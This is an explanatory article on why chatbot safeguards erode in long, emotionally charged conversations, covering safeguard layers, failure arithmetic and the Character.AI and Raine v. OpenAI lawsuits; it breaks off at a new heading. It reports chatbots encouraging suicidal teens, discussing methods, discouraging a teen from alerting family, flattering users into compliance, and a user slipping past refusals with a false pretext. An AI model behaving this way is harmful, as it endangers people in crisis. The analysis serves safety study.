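# How chatbot safeguards weaken in long, emotionally charged conversations

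## How chatbots are meant to respond to a suicidal user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI answer typed messages using a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to predict which words come next. Some companies offer chatbots as general assistants and others as companions with a personality. People confide in both kinds, sometimes about wanting to die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents has turned to a chatbot to fill a gap in mental health care.

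Developers have responded with safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop a chatbot from harming a user in crisis, including model training, output filters and product limits. The developers say these mostly work in short exchanges. They have failed in some long, intimate conversations, and parents have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. One failure is drift into compliance, in which a chatbot gradually goes along with something it earlier refused or redirected. The other is a scripted referral to a helpline or professional that the user experiences as rejection.

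The number of suicidal users is large but uncertain. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is a looser standard and counts messages rather than users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own methods for detecting these rare conversations, and the company warned that it might change materially as those methods improve.

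### How a chatbot produces a reply

The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one another time.

The model keeps nothing between messages. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent and "stateless", so to carry on a conversation, the program around the model resends the earlier messages with each new one. A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply. At turn 40, the input holds the 39 earlier user messages, the 39 replies to them, and the new message. If the reply at turn 12 went slightly wrong, it is part of the input at every later turn for as long as the program keeps sending it.

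When a model writes a reply, it can read only the text in its context window, which includes earlier messages. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model that long powered ChatGPT, had a window of 128,000 tokens, very roughly the length of a novel. Anthropic's recent Claude models take up to a million. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat program can drop the oldest messages first or replace them with a summary. The model may then reply without seeing something the user disclosed in the first hour.

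### The safeguards in order

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes what the company called a stack of layered safeguards in ChatGPT. It is a useful example because it covers nearly every layer used across the industry and openly acknowledges some of the gaps.

The first safeguard is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, redirect or respond with care. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language, so someone who writes that they want to hurt themselves should get an acknowledgement of their feelings and encouragement to seek help. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers, and decides what counts as appropriate from a mix of feedback from real people and data built on its own idea of Claude's character. GPT-5,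 which OpenAI released in August 2025, added a method called safe completions, which trains the model to give a partial or high-level answer where a full one would be dangerous. Training gives a model strong tendencies rather than a rule that the software checks before each reply, so the chance of a bad reply never quite reaches zero, and developers add other safeguards.

The next safeguard is system instructions, text that the company places before the conversation. OpenAI's August 2025 list omits them, but Anthropic counts them among its main tools and publishes its instructions for Claude, which include guidance on sensitive conversations. System instructions share a context window with the user's messages and influence the reply in the same way, as text the model conditions on.

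A classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that scores messages for risk and can block a reply or trigger a response. ChatGPT's classifiers check replies against the safety training and block those that violate it, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI admitted that some content had got through, usually because the classifier had scored its severity too low, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

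Setting a classifier to catch more suicidal messages also makes it flag more messages that show no such signs. By OpenAI's figure, 0.05% of messages carry signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages would catch 450 but also flag about 10,000 others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. A stricter setting would catch some of the 50 it missed, but it would also interrupt thousands more people who were writing fiction, studying or grieving. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

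How a company responds to a suicidal user matters as much as detecting the risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini redirects a user flagged as high-risk to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Claude's classifier displays a banner with links to helplines, and Anthropic's written protocol calls for Claude to remain supportive after the referral.

Helpline referrals are the safeguard most users will recognise. ChatGPT directs people in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and others to findahelpline.com. In August 2025 OpenAI said this logic was built into the model's behaviour. If so, the chatbot generated the referral as part of its reply, and the referral could vary by chance like the rest of the text. A banner triggered by a separate classifier does not depend on what the chatbot writes. Either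 kind helps only if the user acts on it, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, observed that people can easily ignore such messages.

ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during very long sessions, the only safeguard in the list aimed at length itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations where a reminder appeared, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Without the same figure for similar chats that had no reminder, it is hard to say how many of those teenagers were about to stop anyway.

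Human review comes last, and the process OpenAI described in August 2025 offered little to a suicidal user. When OpenAI detected someone planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to a small trained team that could ban the account and refer serious, imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to law enforcement, or that connected suicidal users directly to human support beyond pointing them to outside services. There are other reasons for restraint, since the primer also reports that a police response can be dangerous for some minorities and that some people avoid helplines because they fear a psychiatric hold.

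OpenAI has since brought reviewers into self-harm cases, mostly to alert someone close to the user. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and mentions sharing information with emergency responders where a teenager's safety requires it. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which automated monitoring flags a conversation and trained people review it. If they see a serious concern, a person the user chose in advance gets a short notice without any transcript. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI still generally refers credible and imminent threats to others to the police and directs users who threaten to harm themselves to crisis resources.

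These layers differ in how much of a conversation they use. Every company that Saltz and Leibowicz compared has at least filters that work on a single turn. But a question that looks ordinary alone can mean something quite different after an hour of talk about dying. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives this problem as the reason the company trains its models to use earlier context.

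### Exposure and erosion

A long conversation carries more risk than a short one even if the chatbot never gets any worse. Suppose every reply has the same small chance p of being unsafe, whatever came before. The chance that a given reply is safe is 1 - p, and the chance that n replies are all safe is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n

If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over 50 replies and 26% over 300. This increase comes from exposure to more replies, since the chatbot is as reliable at the end as at the beginning.

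Safeguard erosion is a rise in the chance of an unsafe reply as a conversation goes on. If p(t) is the chance that the reply at turn t is unsafe, given that all earlier replies were safe, then the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 - p(t)). If p(t) rises in a straight line from 0.1% at the first turn to 1% at the 300th, that chance is about 8% over the first 50 replies and about 81% over all 300. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that something like this can happen to ChatGPT.

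Exposure and erosion need different remedies. Exposure shrinks if developers lower p or people have shorter conversations. A developer can lower p at the first turn without reducing erosion, and a test made of single messages won't reveal erosion, however many messages it contains.

Scores for whole conversations also do not settle whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm. A gap of that size can arise without any weakening, because ten independent replies, each with a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, would all be appropriate about 87% of the time. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different criteria. The same arithmetic does not so easily explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 98.7%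 and 78%.

Separating the two requires a failure rate for each turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports these rates for a related case, users who say they intend to treat themselves medically. Across 4,000 conversations with several models, 26.4% of replies to the user's first message were unsafe, compared with 63.0% after the second message and 53.1% after the third. Because the data cover only three turns, the increase may be due more to what the follow-up messages asked for than to the length of the conversation.

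The simple formula assumes that failures at each turn are independent. Under that assumption, those three rates imply that 87% of conversations in the same data contained an unsafe reply, but the observed figure was 71.6%. Failures clustered in the same conversations, so the formula overstated how many users would receive an unsafe reply. It would also understate how many unsafe replies a user received once failures had begun.

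In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested chatbots using statistical methods developed to study how long patients live or machines run. They took factual questions that nine models had first answered correctly, pushed back up to eight times, and recorded when each model gave up the right answer. A sudden change of meaning from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard, the chance that a model would give up its answer at a given point after keeping it until then. More total drift over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues interpreted as a sign of adaptation. Selection might explain some of this, since the conversations that last longest are those that were least likely to fail from the start.

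Whether p(t) rises needs to be established for each model. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models played characters who had to wait about twenty simulated minutes before eating something. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite mostly failed in the first few minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B failed early and then again towards the end. Waiting to eat is very different from talking with someone in crisis, so these patterns may not hold there.

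p(t) is hard to measure in crisis conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores each reply together with only the user message just before it, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the chatbot's behaviour at that point. But this means the scorer can't consider how earlier turns change a reply's meaning. Even when experts can see the whole conversation, they don't always agree on which replies are unsafe. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in mental health conversations, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

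## What the Character.AI lawsuits allege

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented personalities called characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, after leaving Google in 2021, and launched the app in September 2022. Three years later it had about 20 million users, according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). Users make almost all of the characters. Some imitate celebrities or figures from television and games, and others present themselves as therapists, tutors or lovers.

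### Replying in character

To make a character on Character.AI, a user writes a name, a short description, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which is usually sample dialogue. Megan Garcia's complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), began the litigation over the app. According to the complaint, the greeting is the only line the user writes for the character in the chat, and the company's language model produces the rest. The definition therefore works much like the system instructions in a general assistant.

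Garcia's side tested how closely the model follows a character's definition. A tester gave one character the instruction that she would never kiss anyone, and the character kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another character, told never to swear, listed swear words on request. In a new chat, it hesitated but then listed some. Users could not rely on a character's definition to keep it within the limits they set.

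OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to speak as one assistant, and expect that assistant to encounter people in distress. On Character.AI, the text in the context window describes a different character, such as a queen in a fantasy drama. If a user tells the queen that he wants to die, the replies that fit the scene are pleading, anger or a declaration of love. Referring him to a helpline would break the fiction, and a model that is better at keeping up a role is probably less likely to do it. This problem is separate from persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained assistant character as a conversation goes on, because the role is in place from the first message.

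Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a user means. Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, wrote to characters under the names Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero, and a message about death from Aegon might have been part of a plot. Because fiction often involves death, a classifier on such an app would raise even more false alarms than one on a general assistant. There are also reasons to let characters talk about suicide. Shazeer told The Washington Post in 2022 that a bot that acts suicidal could help train a therapist, a remark that Garcia's complaint cites against him.

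A pop-up triggered by the user's words would appear even if the chatbot never broke character, but the deaths described in the lawsuits happened before Character.AI introduced one.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023, and he died on 28 February 2024. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. That August, Google had agreed to license the company's technology and rehire the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

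Over those ten months, Garcia alleges, Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sexual, although he had mentioned his age in them. He withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team, slept too little and fell behind at school. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder without knowing about the app. Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone after trouble with a teacher. Garcia attributes his decline to the app, but her own account describes several troubles at once, and no court ever decided how much each contributed.

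The *Garcia* complaint describes how chatbot characters responded when Sewell talked about suicide. After he raised the subject with the Daenerys character, it repeatedly returned to it and at one point asked whether he had a plan. Crisis counsellors also ask this, to judge how urgently to act. When Sewell expressed doubts about his plan, the character replied that they were no reason not to go ahead. In a 2023 conversation, a character ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual. Shortly before his death, he wrote that he was coming home to the Daenerys character, and it encouraged him. Garcia alleges that the app never offered help or told his parents.

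A plaintiff selected these exchanges, and few of them are dated. Some of the character's replies are labeled "edited" because users could rewrite them. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful, but they expected the company to have the originals.

Character.AI had no crisis pop-up until around October 2024, a company spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post. That was about two years after launch and eight months after Sewell's death. The pop-up directed people who used phrases related to self-harm or suicide to the national lifeline, and the company announced it one day after Garcia sued. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had already shown such messages for years.

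Garcia also alleges that the app had no real barrier to children and that, until about July 2024, the company rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. A small line of text on the screen reminded users that characters' statements were made up, but many characters insisted they were real people when asked.

Character.AI screened some of its model's output before users saw it. In August 2024, a tester on Garcia's side opened an account as a 13-year-old, and a warning about inappropriate content appeared eight times as a character's messages became sexually explicit. The complaint describes no similar check for replies about suicide.

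The complaint does not show a safeguard that worked early and failed later. Sewell's aunt tried the app after his death and, according to the complaint, got the same kind of response to talk of suicide that he had. She had not spent months in romantic conversations with a chatbot, so it is hard to blame the length of his conversations for that failure.

The closest example of drift into compliance comes from another test, in June 2024. When a tester posing as a child wrote of not wanting to be here any more, the character first objected, in role, that the idea was too dangerous, but later in the same conversation it invited the tester to come to its reality.

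Length still mattered because ten months of conversation gave Sewell many occasions to mention suicide, and the app had no crisis pop-up to respond when he did. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) argued that the company had built its characters to prolong conversations, partly by giving them a detailed memory of the user. She also blamed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user at the expense of truth or safety.

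The pop-up would probably have appeared when Sewell wrote plainly about wanting to die, but probably not in his last exchange, which contained no phrase about suicide or self-harm. A safeguard would have had to connect the talk of coming home with what he had written earlier to catch that exchange.

### The Texas and Colorado suits

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024 in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), using initials to protect their children. Michigan Public (2024) reported the main allegations. One child was nine when she first used the app, and her parents say it exposed her to sexual content. A character allegedly described self-harm to the other child, a 17-year-old boy, and told him it felt good. When he complained about limits on his screen time, a character allegedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. His mother, A.F., told the Senate that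 he is autistic (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025).

In the teenager's case, the alleged failure is something the character said unprompted. A crisis pop-up that scans the user's messages for warning phrases could easily miss it. Safety training might have prevented the message, and a classifier on the chatbot's replies might have blocked it. The lines were reported without their place in the conversation, so they can't show that safeguards weakened as it went on. They are consistent with an app that did not screen its characters' replies for encouragement of self-harm, or with one whose screening sometimes missed it.

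The later Colorado suit concerns Juliana Peralta, who was 13. She downloaded the app in August 2023 and died that November, three months before Sewell. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, learned only in 2025 that she had discussed suicide with a character called Hero, based on a figure in a video game. They sued on 16 September 2025.

The Washington Post read 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with the chatbot, Hero, so this account does not rely only on the lawsuit. Hero sympathized when she felt left out by her friends, suggested she tell people in her life how she felt, and encouraged her to keep a therapy appointment her mother had made. When she wrote that she was going to kill herself, Hero told her to stop and said they would work through it together. The suit alleges that Hero also kept urging her to return to the app, and that the company gave her no crisis resources,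 did not alert her parents or the authorities, and did not end the chat. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," Montoya told the Post.

Hero's replies were kinder than those Garcia describes, and they discouraged suicide. The Post found that Hero kept its optimistic tone as Juliana's messages grew darker. The trouble seems to have been that the chatbot stayed the same, since encouragement that suits a child who has fallen out with her friends is dangerously inadequate for a child who has announced a suicide plan. Safeguards can therefore erode while a chatbot's manner stays constant, and a test that looked only for a change in tone would miss this.

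The promise to work through it together also put Hero in the role of helper, whereas a referral would have directed Juliana to a person who could act. She had an appointment with a therapist about a week away, which Hero supported, but the therapist could not know what she had told the app. Character.AI could in principle have known, but it had not yet introduced a pop-up.

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the law firm behind the Florida and Texas cases, filed two more suits on the same day as the Peraltas'. One concerns another Colorado girl, whose parents say chatbots drew her into obscene conversations. The other concerns a New York teenager, called Nina in the filing, who attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, and survived. Sewell had also lost access to his phone shortly before he died. Both teenagers were already struggling, and two cases can't establish that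 losing a character brings on a crisis. But they suggest that a company or parent who cuts off a heavily attached teenager should expect distress and plan for it.

Character.AI declined to comment to the Post on the Colorado litigation. Its spokesperson said the company took user safety very seriously and had invested substantial resources in it. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. Character.AI later restricted what users under 18 could do on the app.

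### What the court decided in May 2025

Character Technologies, its founders and Google asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case before hearing any evidence. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused most of the request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order signed on 20 May 2025. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. The order therefore did not decide what happened to Sewell or why.

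The company's main defence was that the First Amendment gives its users a right to receive what characters write, just as it gives them a right to play video games with scripted characters or read social media posts. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she found that it had relied on the comparison without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech.

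The question for Conway was whether the output expresses anything, and she drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett had asked whether a human being still makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand a decision to an AI model. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", so the company could raise the point again.

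FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. According to the Free Speech Center, the company's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry. The objection has some force, since the Supreme Court has held that video games are protected, and many of them have talking characters. But people wrote those characters' lines, whereas on Character.AI a person writes the character's definition and the model writes the lines. A higher court could reasonably rule either way on whether that is enough for protection.

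The company also argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway held that the app is a product where a claim arises from a defect in its design, but not where the claim concerns the ideas or expressions inside it. The alleged defects she cited included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the human mannerisms built into the characters. On this reasoning, a family has a stronger product claim over a missing safeguard than over a cruel message, even if the message did the harm. A safeguard that fails after many turns would presumably also count as a design defect, but Garcia had not pleaded this and the court did not consider it.

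The negligence claims went ahead because, taking the allegations as true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Google stayed in the case on the theories that it had supplied part of the product and that it had knowingly helped the company distribute it. Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law usually requires physical contact and the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother.

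### The settlements

Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle before the case reached a jury, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The agreements covered five cases in four states: Garcia's in Florida, the families' in Texas, two in Colorado and Nina's in New York. The parties did not disclose the terms.

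A trial would have tested the parts of these accounts that outsiders can't check. Garcia made many of her claims about the company's decisions "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The company's records could have shown what safety training its model had received on suicide, whether anyone had considered a crisis pop-up before October 2024, and what the characters wrote before any editing. The published excerpts are too sparse to show whether replies grew worse over the months, but full, dated transcripts could have shown this.

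The day after the settlement news, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot.

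## What the ChatGPT lawsuits allege and how OpenAI answers

The Character.AI cases settled before outsiders could read full, dated transcripts. A suit against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, offers more detail. After he died, his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his devices, and their lawyers have quoted the logs by date and tallied their contents. OpenAI interprets the same logs very differently.

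### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam died on 11 April 2025. On 26 August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. In the *Complaint* (Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), they allege that OpenAI caused their son's death by designing ChatGPT defectively and failing to warn properly of its dangers. The timeline below comes from Edelson PC's longer *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October. It is the family's account, which OpenAI disputes.

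In September 2024 Adam was using ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. He also asked it about universities and becoming a doctor, and in October he used it to study for his driving test. Late that autumn he began to write about himself. He said he felt lonely and anxious, and had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained that numbness can follow a loss and offered to talk more. The lawyers fault it for not suggesting a professional, although many sympathetic adults would have answered a first message like that similarly.

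In December he wrote that it calmed him to know suicide was possible if things went badly wrong. The reply, as the lawyers quote it, acknowledged how hard this was to share and said that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an escape. The quoted text does not encourage him to seek help, although OpenAI's safety training was meant to make ChatGPT do so. If the quotation is complete, the safeguard failed at the first disclosure, before any long conversation about suicide could have weakened it.

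The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam. It would answer his questions in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and he would then ask for more. On 10 March he asked whether it considered him suicidal. It identified the danger, replying that he was describing active suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to.

On 21 March ChatGPT resisted one of Adam's questions and gave him crisis resources. He then offered a harmless explanation, of a kind ChatGPT had suggested earlier, and it answered in detail. He returned in the early hours of the next morning after a suicide attempt, and by 4 April he had told ChatGPT about three more. According to the filing, the chatbot's replies were uneven. After the third attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. After the fourth, it gave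 first aid advice, then moved on to his depression when he made light of the injury.

In late March Adam also wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. The Raines allege that ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered itself as the first place where someone would really see him. This may be the most damaging allegation in the filing, because Adam was proposing to let his family find out and the reply discouraged it.

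The family alleges that in the last week of his life, ChatGPT discussed his plans approvingly, offered to help him write a letter to his parents and answered technical questions about his preparations. The filing gives two dates for the letter offer, five days before his death and one day before, so even a detailed complaint needs checking against the logs.

Only some of this looks like drift into compliance. The December reply followed no earlier refusal, and the refusal on 21 March lasted a single turn. The April replies are the worst, which is consistent with safeguards eroding over months. But a model that was never reliable on such questions would also have failed more visibly by then, because Adam's messages had become far more specific.

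The Raines' lawyers blame OpenAI for loosening its rules on conversations about self-harm. They cite the company's August 2025 admission that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, but they call that explanation a "distraction" and write that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. They have a legal reason to focus on the rule change. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, the amended complaint changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which a deliberate rule change supports better than an engineering weakness does.

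### What the counts measure

According to the plaintiffs' figures, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply, and so did the share of it that touched on self-harm. The table's weekly flags and hours come from Edelson PC, and its daily chats and percentages come from *News Alert*.

| Period | Chats a day | Chats with self-harm language | Messages flagged a week | Time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | | 2 to 3 | under 1 hour |
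| January 2025 | a few dozen | 1.6% | | |
| March 2025 | 200 | 11% | | 3.7 hours |
| April 2025 | 300 | 17% | over 20 | |

"Chats" here probably means messages. The amended complaint alleges that Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks, and elsewhere gives a figure of more than 650 messages a day between him and ChatGPT. The figures are consistent if the second includes ChatGPT's replies.

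Rising volume increases the chance of an unsafe reply even if the safeguards don't weaken. If "a few dozen" means 36, then 1.6% of 36 chats is about 0.6 a day in January, and 17% of 300 is 51 a day in April. If, for illustration, each reply to such a message has a fixed 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply on a given day rises from about 0.6% to about 40%.

The rising share of self-harm messages is little evidence of how well ChatGPT handled the subject. Adam may have been getting worse and bringing it up more often. The chatbot's replies may also have drawn him back to it, as his parents believe, and each could have fed the other. Showing that the safeguards weakened would require tracking the fraction of self-harm messages that drew an unsafe reply, month by month or turn by turn.

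Even a rise in that fraction over several months could have other causes. Adam's logs cover many separate conversations, and each new one starts with an almost empty context window, apart from whatever ChatGPT's memory feature has saved from earlier ones. According to the complaint, that memory included his age and his remark that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". OpenAI also updates its models and rules while people are using them. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT refused to advise him about drugs until the company launched GPT-4o in 2024, and then began to do so. To a user, the effect of a model change can look the same as safeguards weakening under repeated requests.

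Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. The lawyers present this as evidence that the chatbot kept pressing the subject. The counts are hard to interpret, though, because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than a teenager's messages, and a chatbot uses the word every time it refers someone to the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by name. A careful counsellor might also use the word more often than the person they were helping.

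The family says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If OpenAI had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have had 23 chances to intervene in more than three months. Acting on every flag would have interrupted many other users by mistake. But twenty flags a week from one account are much stronger evidence of risk than one flag. A safeguard that added up each user's scores could have set a modest threshold for each message and still identified Adam early. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations in this way, and alleges that its systems never stopped any of Adam's. The last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to the complaint, although the chatbot's reply showed that it had recognised what he was asking about.

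The plaintiffs' numbers also don't quite fit together. In April, 51 chats a day with self-harm language would be more than 350 a week, but OpenAI's classifier flagged a little over 20 a week. Either the lawyers counted self-harm language much more loosely than the classifier does, or 300 chats a day was a peak rather than an average. The direction of the trend is probably right, since several measures show it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

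### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that a "full reading of his chat history shows" that ChatGPT did not cause it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The defence has four main parts, and some draw support from the Raines' own filing.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* adds that the company's count covers about nine months of use, which would mean he started using ChatGPT a couple of months before the family's timeline begins. If the figure is right, the referral safeguard did not stop working entirely, and a jury could reasonably ask why more than a hundred prompts to seek help would not count as a warning.

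OpenAI also says that Adam was at risk long before he used the app, and that he had told ChatGPT about several years of "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm," including recurring suicidal thoughts. The amended complaint supports this, quoting a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also says that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

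This is the strongest part of the defence because it bears on whether the conversations changed the outcome. It doesn't settle the case, though. Under California law, the test is generally whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in a harm, which leaves room for other causes, and the safeguards are meant for people already at risk. OpenAI's account of what Adam told ChatGPT also creates a difficulty for its defence. If he wrote that people were ignoring him, his chats contained information that no one else had put together, and OpenAI had no process for passing it on.

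The company's argument from its terms of use looks weaker. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says Adam broke rules that require minors to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and forbid anyone to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* also reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. That claim has some basis, since the complaint shows him giving a false reason on 21 March. Novelists and students ask chatbots innocent questions about suicide, and the chatbots can't check who is asking.

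But a rule against using a product for self-harm is unlikely to restrain someone who is suicidal, and product liability law usually holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. OpenAI can hardly be surprised by such misuse, given its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. By 21 March, Adam had also told ChatGPT plainly, more than once, that he was thinking of killing himself. The explanation would not have gotten past a safeguard that took those messages into account.

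Finally, OpenAI says that the family quoted selectively. *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* quotes the company's blog post of the same day, which says that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The amended complaint partly supports this. In the exchange of 21 March, the lawyers print the harmful answer but replace the refusal before it with a short summary in brackets. The opening pages quote part of ChatGPT's last reply but omit a line asking Adam to keep talking before he did anything final, which appears thirty pages later. Any plaintiff's lawyer selects, and restoring the missing lines does not make the others safe, but the selection means that a reader of the complaint sees referrals and refusals less often than Adam did.

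### How both sets of numbers can be true

The same logs can contain both more than a hundred referrals and a long series of dangerous replies. *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, which relays Futurism's report on the family's amended complaint, says that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times but directed Adam to the 988 line in only 20% of "those explicit interactions".

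OpenAI's "more than 100" referrals is roughly what the family's own figure implies. If each of the 1,275 mentions came in a separate reply, 20% would be 255 referrals. If each explicit reply used the word two or three times, there would have been about 500 such replies and about 100 referrals. OpenAI's count may also include replies that urged Adam to talk to someone he trusted without naming 988. The company reports how many times the safeguard worked, but by the family's figure, about four in five explicit replies carried no referral to the helpline.

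According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and dangerous information together, so a single message could count both as a direction to seek help and as the harm itself. The complaint also concedes that when Adam wrote in March that he was about to kill himself, the chatbot responded to each message by gently suggesting he reach out, then kept talking. Fortune (2025), reporting on the original complaint, similarly wrote that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not.

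Neither total shows when the referrals came. The numbers would be the same if the chatbot gave a referral in one of every five explicit replies from December until April, or if it gave them most of the time at first and rarely at the end. The safeguard would have eroded only in the second case, since in the first it was weak throughout. A monthly count of explicit messages and referrals would show which happened. Both sides have the logs needed to make that count, but neither appears to have published one.

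The hundred repetitions OpenAI counts might show that the safeguard was persistent, but they might also show that it had no stronger response available. ChatGPT responded in much the same way to a teenager who reported four suicide attempts in two weeks as to one who mentioned a dark thought, and at the time it had no system for alerting a human reviewer or a relative.

### Amaurie Lacey and Mathias Habib

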